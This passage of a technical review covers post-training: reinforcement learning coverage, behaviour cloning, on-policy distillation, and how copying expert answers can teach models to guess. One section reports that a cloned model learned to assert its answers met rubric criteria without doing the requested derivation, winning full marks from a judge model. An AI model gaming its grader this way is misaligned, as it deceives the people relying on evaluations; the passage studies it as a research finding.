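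This problem also affects methods other than GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers barely differ, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. In its experiments, the most promising remedy was a brief imitation stage, and imitating answers to as few as 1% of the prompts could be enough.

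*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the effect directly by taking models that differ in how likely they are to produce a particular quotation and rewarding them only when they produce it. Success depended strongly on the starting probability, and training failed when that probability was negligible. This task is closer to recalling a fact than most tasks used to study coverage, because the model has to produce one specific string.

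DPO can avoid the sampling problem if its pairs include answers from a source other than the starting policy. For example, an expert's answer can be the preferred one even if the policy would never have written it. But developers usually sample both answers from the starting policy, and if that policy is always wrong, the pairs only show which wrong answer judges liked better.

### Where the formula stops being a guide

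The derivation describes the best policy for one prompt, assuming an exactly correct reward and unlimited training, but real runs end before reaching that policy. If the starting policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.001, the best policy gives it 5% of the time. With eight samples per group, however, only about one group in 125 would initially contain a correct answer, and training may finish before the model learns much from those groups. Coverage also changes during training because online methods sample from the current policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model's initial coverage may not last.

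The assumption that each prompt stands alone is the least realistic, since all prompts share the same parameters. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that the effects run in both directions in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They collected mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. On retesting, it solved 0.6% of them at a single attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 256 such problems raised that to 13.6%. A few lucky successes gave training something to build on, so a start near zero is not a permanent barrier.

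Adding about 1,000 easier problems to the same training cut the figure to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving performance on prompts that already yield rewards, which hinders improvement on prompts that yield none. The easy problems supplied nearly all of the early signal, and the resulting updates slowed progress on the hard ones.

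Some developers discard the prompts that give no signal. In *RETOOLSQL*, a system for turning questions into database queries, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) draw twelve times as many prompts as each step needs and keep only those whose sampled answers receive different rewards. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the prompts it always fails.

### When imitation widens coverage

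If reinforcement learning needs at least some successes, a warm start can supply them. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, with and without each stage. They tested it on statistical analysis tasks. Given a scientific question and a dataset, the model has to choose a method, run it in the statistical language R, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

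For the imitation stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 worked analyses of synthetic tasks, of which 3,851 passed automatic checks against the known answers and were kept. The test tasks come from published research and teaching materials. In the table, a success requires the right decision and a p-value close to the reference value.

| | Easy: one attempt | Easy: any of three | Hard: one attempt | Hard: any of three |
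|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 54.7% | 13.2% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.4% | 48.2% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Imitation only | 30.2% | 59.6% | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 74.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% |

On the easy tasks, behaviour cloning made the model less accurate on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in three. Reinforcement learning alone improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced the number of tasks the model could solve in three attempts. When reinforcement learning started from the cloned model, it turned the wider coverage into first-attempt accuracy. A developer who looked only at single-attempt accuracy would have rejected the cloned model as a starting point.

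Three attempts are a crude measure of coverage, and part of the gain probably came from finishing more tasks. The reward was zero unless the model produced its reasoning, executable code and a readable answer. Miao and colleagues compared one attempt per task from the original and final models. Operational failures fell from 43.5% to 8.5%, while wrong choices of method fell only from 11.8% to 6.8%. The tasks supply the data and test statistical judgement and coding, so the results provide little evidence about factual recall.

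Kakkar and colleagues found the same two effects with Gemma 4, an instruction-tuned model of 31 billion parameters. Imitating verified solutions raised the chance that 16 attempts at a hard question would include a correct query, and reinforcement learning raised accuracy at a single attempt. Starting with imitation raised the final share of correct queries only slightly, from 73.7% to 74.3%. A model that already solves most of the questions has less to gain from wider coverage.

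### When imitation narrows it

Because cloning rewards only the demonstrator's own tokens, repeated passes over the same answers make the policy surer of that wording and leave less probability for anything else. Researchers commonly track this with token entropy. For a context $h$, meaning the prompt and the answer so far, it is

$$H(h) = -\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Averaging over the positions in the model's own answers gives one number for the policy. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy collapse is a fall so steep that the policy's samples become nearly identical.

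Longer imitation lowers the policy's entropy. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion*, average entropy before reinforcement learning fell from 0.227 after one pass over the data to 0.120 after nearly six. Reinforcement learning then tends to lower it further, as Nakano and colleagues noted in WebGPT. Verma describes the mechanism as a loop: rewarding successes concentrates the policy, the concentrated policy produces fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even smaller set. A heavily cloned policy enters this loop with little variety left, although a DeepSeek model given the same reinforcement learning did not enter it.

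In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people to test two kinds of imitation on their hard mathematics problems. They trained the model to imitate either complete reference solutions or the opening of a solution followed by a correct continuation that the model had generated itself. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training.

| | Hard problems: one attempt | Hard problems: any of 16 | AIME 2025: one attempt |
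|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Imitating openings plus own continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| Solution openings as hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

Qu and colleagues introduce both imitation baselines as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but later present reinforcement learning on top of a warm start as a further experiment, so the two imitation rows may show fine-tuning alone. Either way, copying full solutions slightly improved results on the problems it covered and made them much worse on AIME. In the further experiment, which used the openings with the model's own continuations, token entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the warm-started model solved barely more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone did.

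Qu and colleagues report that many training passes over the solutions made the model memorise them, while stopping after a few left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions. Published proofs omit most of the searching and checking that a reasoning model does to reach an answer, so training a model to imitate them also changes how it solves problems.

High entropy does not solve the problem either. When Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping its entropy high, entropy rose uncontrollably and the hard problems stayed unsolved. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, whereas coverage depends on whether any of that probability falls on a correct answer. Low entropy is desirable when the model knows a fact, because a policy that outputs "Canberra" 99% of the time when asked for Australia's capital has lost no useful alternatives.

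Their own method uses the expert's solution as a hint. For each hard problem, they find the shortest opening of the human solution from which the model can reach a correct answer at least once, and put it in the prompt. The model then writes the rest, and reinforcement learning rewards the result. Only half of the training prompts include a hint, and what the model learned with hints carried over to problems without them. The method avoids the collapse because the model never has to reproduce the expert's words, and the hints still give reinforcement learning some successes to reward.

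The difference between the demonstrations and the model's own outputs seems to matter in other tasks too. For agents that search for information, *Plan Before Search* (2026) reports that a single pass over examples close to what the model would write itself repaired several kinds of poor starting policy. Well-formed examples from a much larger 72-billion-parameter model could still destabilise the reinforcement learning that followed. Expert answers can differ just as much from what the model would write.

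### On-policy distillation

Another way to stay close to the model's own habits is on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, reads that answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

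This differs from behaviour cloning in two ways. First, the text before each token comes from the student, so the teacher can correct the student after its own mistakes. Suppose the student, answering the blood-pressure question, has just recommended taking an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together. The physician's answer used for cloning never contains that sentence, so the student can't learn from it what should come next, but a teacher can favour words that retract the advice. Second, the target is a full distribution, so "ARB" and "angiotensin receptor blocker" can both receive probability, whereas cloning would push one of them towards zero.

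*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as warm starts for health questions from HealthBench. Each question has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Rubrics suit fields where expert answers are scarce. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the highest possible total. Teacher models that could see the rubrics wrote the answers for the imitation stage, so this is again imitation of a model. The table gives scores on 500 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in training.

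| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Distillation only | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, imitation helped Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B would have done better without it. The later in the imitation stage they started reinforcement learning, the lower the final scores on the held-out prompts were for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best run after imitation came close to the best run after distillation.

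The score at the end of the warm start did not predict these differences. Cloned and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-3B reached similar HealthBench scores, but the distilled version had higher token entropy and gained more from reinforcement learning. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics and science in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. Their cloned and distilled models began reinforcement learning at similar accuracy, with the cloned ones slightly ahead on average, but after 260 steps the cloned models reached 33–37% and the distilled ones 39–43%.

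There is only weak evidence that entropy is the explanation. In the experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, the cloned and distilled models overlapped in starting entropy, and some cloned models started with more entropy than distilled ones but still finished lower. Wang and colleagues raised the entropy of their cloned model by having the teacher write more varied answers, but the reward after 200 steps of reinforcement learning hardly changed (0.709 against 0.711). The quality of the imitated answers also made little difference. Scores after 300 steps were similar whether the model imitated the teacher's four best answers to each prompt or its four worst.

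Another possible explanation is the choice of prompts. Cloning sets often keep only answers a checker has marked correct. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) notes that its cloned models were therefore never trained on the hardest questions, while its distilled models were.

A warm start can also give probability to answers that should have none. On a set of science questions, Wang and colleagues found that the cloned model increasingly generated statements that its answer was factual and met the criteria, without the derivation the question asked for. The judge often gave such answers full marks. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75% of the cloned model's answers and 2% of the distilled model's. With a stricter judge that required evidence, the cloned model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40, while the distilled model's stayed at 0.89.

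Wang and colleagues suspect that the student copied some claims of this kind from the answers of the teacher, which had been told to maximise its rubric score. Under the closed-form solution, an answer with a high reward and a nonzero starting probability then becomes more likely, whether or not the reward is deserved.

### Solutions and facts

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, database queries and statistical analyses, where the model is given the information it needs or can look it up, and success depends on combining steps correctly. HealthBench rubrics include factual accuracy but combine it in a single score with safety and how well the answer serves the user. None of these experiments measures how many facts a model can recall or whether it abstains when it should.

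Coverage is weaker evidence of ability for facts than for mathematics. In mathematics, a rare correct solution usually shows that the model has the necessary skills but seldom combines them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this as a prominent view of reinforcement learning, supported by the finding that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. A rare correct answer to a factual question may instead be luck. Suppose a model knows only that a hospital opened within a particular twenty-year period and guesses each year equally often. Each guess has a 5% chance of being right, so 64 samples have a 96% chance of including the right year, even though the model does not know it.

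Rewarding the lucky guess would teach the model the date for that hospital, but it would still know only a range for the next one. The habit of guessing would carry over. With the rewards used earlier, a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right earns −0.9 on average, while an abstention earns 0. Training over many such questions therefore favours declining, as long as the starting policy declines often enough for abstentions to appear in the samples.

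Hints have a similar weakness. The opening of a proof can lead a model to steps it can complete, but a hint about a date either leaves the model guessing or gives away the answer. Qu and colleagues concede that some problems require knowledge the model lacks, and that developers may then have to train on the expert's solution.

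## Whether copying experts teaches a model to guess

When a model lacks a fact, training on an expert's answer may teach it that fact. The training may also teach it to answer other questions as if it knew things it does not. Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, made this argument in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out Schulman's version at greater length. The argument has four steps:

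1. Experts know facts that the model does not.
2. The cloning loss rewards the expert's answer whether or not the model knows the fact behind it.
3. The model cannot tell which answers rested on knowledge it lacks.
4. It therefore learns to assert an answer every time, and carries the habit over to new questions.

Schulman used two questions about Star Wars to illustrate how training on expert answers can teach a model to guess. A base model trained on text about the films already associates them with science fiction, so training it to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre teaches it to use information it already has. If its pretraining text never mentioned the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" when asked for that film's title teaches it to produce a title without having that information.

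Goldberg adds that the outcome depends on what the model learns from the second example. If it memorises the question and answer, this does no harm but teaches it nothing useful for other questions. If it generalises, it learns to make up titles. He calls this teaching the model to lie, although the argument doesn't require any intent to deceive. He limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the text contains the facts.

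Gao's version can be written as a formula. Let $h$ stand for whatever the expert knows and the model does not. The best copy of the expert that a model without $h$ can achieve is an average over the possible values of $h$, weighted by how likely each one looks to the model:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(y\mid x) = \sum_h P(h\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x, h)$$

Sampling from this average gives the same results as drawing a value of $h$ at random and then answering like an expert who had looked up that value. The model therefore guesses the fact but words it as confidently as the expert would.

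A gap in ability has the same effect as a gap in knowledge. Someone good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will make mistakes. Developers could in principle put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model will guess without warning.

Cloning can also teach a model to withhold answers, when a less knowledgeable demonstrator writes "I don't know" in response to questions the model could have answered. Goldberg expects both guessing and withholding in open models trained on GPT's answers, because those models and GPT have learned different facts. Human experts can cause both faults too. A cardiologist's demonstrations might make a model overconfident about heart drugs and needlessly hesitant about skin conditions. Withholding is usually less dangerous than guessing, but it can lead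 developers to underestimate how many questions the model can answer.

### Four equally likely answers

Suppose a training set contains many questions about where minor painters were born. The experts look up every painter and name the town. For each question the model can narrow the birthplace to four towns but has no reason to prefer any of them. If it gives the towns probabilities $q_1$ to $q_4$, its expected loss is

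$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \log q_3 + \log q_4\right)$$

because each town is equally likely to be the one the expert wrote. Any probability left over goes to "I don't know", which no expert ever writes. The table compares four policies.

| Probability of each town | Probability of "I don't know" | Expected loss | Sampled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.39 | 75% |
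| 20% | 20% | 1.61 | 60% |
| 97% for one, 1% for each of the others | 0% | 3.46 | 75% |
| 1% | 96% | 4.61 | 3% |

The first policy has the lowest possible loss. It is also calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often it is right, so a quarter of the answers to which it gives a 25% chance are correct. The third policy is overconfident, and its loss is much higher. But a reader of the first policy's answers sees only a sentence naming a town as the painter's birthplace, without the probability, and that sentence is false three times out of four. Always choosing the most probable town instead of sampling would not help, since no town is more probable than the rest.

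To be honest, the model would have to say that it doesn't know which of the four towns is right. The loss penalises that answer because the experts knew the right town and so never said they didn't. The last policy makes by far the fewest false claims but has the highest loss of the four policies.

Adding some abstentions to the data does not necessarily fix this. Suppose records are missing for 10% of the painters, so the experts abstain on questions about them, and the model cannot tell which painters these are. The clone will abstain 10% of the time, give the right town 22.5% of the time and give a wrong one 67.5% of the time. It has learned how often the experts lacked an answer, which is a poor guide to how often it lacks one itself.

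The example describes new questions. A large model could memorise every town in the training questions after enough passes over them. Repeated passes also tend to lower a policy's entropy, so a real clone may put most of its probability on one town and lose its calibration as well.

### When answering pays

Whether a guess is worth making depends on the cost of being wrong. Give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer $-c$ and an abstention 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns more than an abstention, on average, when

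$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any guess is worthwhile. The confidence needed to justify answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Guessing among the four towns is worthwhile only if $c$ is below one third, which might suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses. The cloning loss has no equivalent of $c$, so a developer who wants a cautious model has to change the training answers or the loss.

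### Gaps in knowledge

The first step of the argument is most likely to hold for rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Base models seldom make mistakes on facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday. An expert's answer to a common medical question may therefore contain little information that a large model lacks, while an answer about a rare disease could contain a great deal.

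The second step needs no experiment, since it follows from the formula for the loss. The other two are claims about how models behave.

### Testing whether the habit carries over

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the last step with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They graded questions by how badly the base model did before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. Questions with many wrong answers count as unfamiliar, which closely matches depending on facts the model doesn't know.

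Their hypothesis is that the model finds it hard to learn a separate answer for every unfamiliar training question, so it learns a single distribution of answers that fits all of them as well as possible. They call this a "blind guess". For behaviour cloning it is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples. $P$ does not depend on the question, and the best choice is simply how often each answer occurs in that set. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this distribution when it met unfamiliar questions later.

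The first experiment used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. One model was trained on a set in which the correct letters were spread evenly. A second was trained on a set in which the correct letter for every unfamiliar question was B or C, in equal proportion. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, as in the example of the four towns. The second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

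An experiment on TriviaQA compared three ways of labelling the training questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, instead abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

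These results support the claim that labels on unfamiliar questions shape how a model responds to new ones. They are weaker evidence that training on unknown facts causes the guessing, because none of the three TriviaQA models was trained only on familiar questions with correct answers. Such a model might have guessed just as much, since it would never have seen an abstention either.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically stop a model from guessing. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain.

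They found a similar problem in reward models. For biographies and plot summaries, they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and another on Llama 2's, with both sets of answers scored by FActScore. Some true claims in GPT-3.5's answers were unfamiliar to the first reward model, which was built on Llama 2, so it learned to give high scores to claims it could not assess. Llama 2's own unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so the reward model trained on them learned to give such claims low scores. The table gives the average share of true facts after each kind of training.

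| | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model made at least as many true claims as the behaviour-cloned model and far fewer false ones, so its higher score did not come simply from writing less.

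Kang and colleagues tuned their models for one task at a time, and they concede that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar. Later work complicates their account. *PRISM* (2026) cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues which found that training on poorly stored facts led models to give generic, plausible answers even when they held the relevant knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false answers to models forgetting facts they already knew, a different mechanism from learning to guess.

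### Guessing before and after cloning

Some of the guessing begins before any expert has written an answer. Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss on ordinary text, whose writers also knew things that the model cannot work out. Kalai and colleagues connect the resulting errors to a sorting task. Mix correct answers with an equal number of random wrong ones, and use the model's own probabilities to separate the two groups. For questions with $C$ possible answers, one of them correct and no option to abstain, they prove that

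$$\text{error rate when answering} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\times\text{lowest possible error rate when sorting}$$

A model that assigns four towns equal probability can sort them no better than chance, so its sorting error is 50%. The bound is then $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.5$, or 75%, which equals the share of wrong answers in the example.

False answers are still avoidable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and returns "I don't know" for everything else would make no errors. But its probabilities would no longer match the text it learned from, so it would not be calibrated in the sense that pretraining encourages. Training for calibrated probabilities can therefore conflict with training for honest statements.

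Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to keep guessing. Grading by accuracy sets the penalty $c$ to zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

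| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects a remedy for hallucination. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This cut errors but also accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on the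 penalty for errors.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look harmful. It does not measure how much such scores have influenced the models companies release, or how much guessing would remain if every benchmark penalised errors. Accuracy scores also give developers little reason to add abstentions to the expert answers, so grading and cloning can reinforce each other.

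### Whether the model can tell what it knows

The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because models may have a usable signal of what they know. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. Schulman thought models could estimate whether they knew the answer, at least for simple questions. Kang and colleagues' second TriviaQA model also learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions that it had not seen in training. It must have used some cue, perhaps an internal sign of uncertainty or just the obscurity of the subject.

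A signal of this kind weakens the third step, but ordinary cloning still teaches the model to guess. If experts answer every question, the loss is lowest when the model never abstains, however clearly the signal indicates uncertainty. Random abstentions don't help either, because they are unrelated to what the model knows. Cloning can teach the model to use the signal only if the training answers change with the model's knowledge.

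That also makes Goldberg's conclusion too strong. He argued that developers must use reinforcement learning because they do not know which facts the model has learned, but they can find out much of this by testing the model before training. R-Tuning, a method described in *KARL* (2026), samples several answers to each question and changes the label to "I don't know" where the model is uncertain. With a penalty of 3 for errors, the threshold derived earlier suggests keeping the expert's answer if more than 9 of 12 sampled answers are correct and replacing it with "I don't know" otherwise.

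This method has several drawbacks. The labels fit only the model that the developer questioned, so a different base model needs new ones. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), which weights training examples by how well the model knows them, acknowledges that repeated sampling requires much more computation for each example. Long answers are harder to handle, because replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would discard the parts that the model does know. Someone has to remove only the unfamiliar claims, and Kang and colleagues warn that collecting such answers can be expensive. The signal is also likely to fail on misconceptions, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

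Even recent models only partly use whatever signal they have. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalties in the questions, their four models abstained more often as the penalties rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

According to The Decoder, Schulman proposed using demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, so that cloning teaches the model how to do these things and reinforcement learning teaches it when. Goldberg also suggests first training the model on some examples of abstaining, so that reinforcement learning has abstentions to reward. He warns that the model may then say "I don't know" too often, and that rewards that prevent this are hard to get right.

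## How training on new facts damages facts the model already knew

The guessing argument is about questions that a model could never answer, but cloning can also make a model fail on questions it used to answer correctly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this damage by controlling how many of the training facts were new to the model.

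The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from the public database Wikidata. One example is "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France". The answers come from a database rather than from experts or models, but the experiment is still relevant to expert demonstrations because it applies the cloning loss to correct answers that the model may not know.

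### Four degrees of knowing

To find out which facts were new to the base model, Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 of its answers to each question. They put ten different sets of four solved examples before the question, because the choice of examples can change the answer. With each set, they took one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the results to sort the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK.

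| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

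An answer had to match the database exactly to count as correct. In a hand check of 100 answers that did not match, 90% were wrong, and most of the others were paraphrases. The Unknown label also proved reliable after training, when no model compared below answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. WeaklyKnown is a less reliable label, since a question can receive it from one lucky guess in 160. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) drops that category and uses only three levels.

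### Slow learning and late damage

Each training set had the same number of questions, covering 12 types such as birthplaces and capitals. The share of unknown facts varied from none to all. The training and test questions had no people, places or other entities in common, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

Gekhman and colleagues trained each model for 50 passes over the data, enough for it to reproduce every training answer. They also examined each model at the pass where it did best on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and tenth. Ending training at that point is called early stopping.

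Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, however long training lasted. Training sets with more unknown facts also had fewer known facts to learn from, which could itself have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the unknown facts from each set and trained again on what was left. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, models trained with the unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

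The timing reflects how slowly the model learns unknown facts. At the early-stopping point it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The damage came later, as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues summarised this with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|\mathcal{D}|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

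Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the training set. The estimates were $\beta_0 = 36.9$, $\beta_{\text{kn}} = 7.3$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}} = -8.3$, and the line explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half of a training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the fiftieth pass.

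The regression cannot prove that learning the unknown facts causes the fall, because models learn more of these facts the longer they train. However, models trained only on known facts hardly deteriorated over the same 50 passes, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

The damage also reached seven types of question that were absent from training. Learning where places are located, for example, can make a model worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these types, compared with up to 14 on the types used in training. The regression coefficients shrank to 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones.

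### Facts the model half knows

In another experiment, each training set came from a single category. The table shows accuracy on the full test set at both stopping points. It also shows accuracy on the test questions that the base model knew best, measured after 50 training passes.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
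| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training to the end on only unknown facts reduced overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

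Surprisingly, training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knew best. At early stopping, accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown questions. The test facts were different from the training facts, so the model had not memorised them during training. It seems to have become better at retrieving facts it held insecurely. A developer who keeps only the answers a model already gives every time would therefore discard some of the most useful examples. The natural mixture did as well as MaybeKnown facts with early stopping, but it lost more accuracy in longer training.

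*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) also found that five LLaMA models from Meta generally became less accurate when answering from memory once the training set passed 240 examples. At 1,920 examples, accuracy varied considerably with how well the model had already known the facts in the training set.

### Stopping early or declining to answer

Developers can use early stopping without knowing which facts are new, as long as they have a set of test questions. It is harder to apply when a model learns many tasks at once, because each may have a different best stopping point. Developers may also use ratings to choose when to stop, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT, and training could then easily continue after the model starts to lose facts.

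Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered slightly fewer questions, with the same accuracy on those it answered.

Those percentages don't show the drop in correct answers, which at early stopping fell from 43% of all test questions with the original labels to about 36% with the changed ones. Wrong answers fell more, from 57% to about 22%. Under the scoring rule used earlier for guessing, the model trained on the changed labels scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a correct one.

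### When a whole kind of fact is new

The overall share of unknown facts can understate the danger. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on repeated biographies of 2,000 of these people and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the 3,000 and tested it on known people who were not in the fine-tuning questions.

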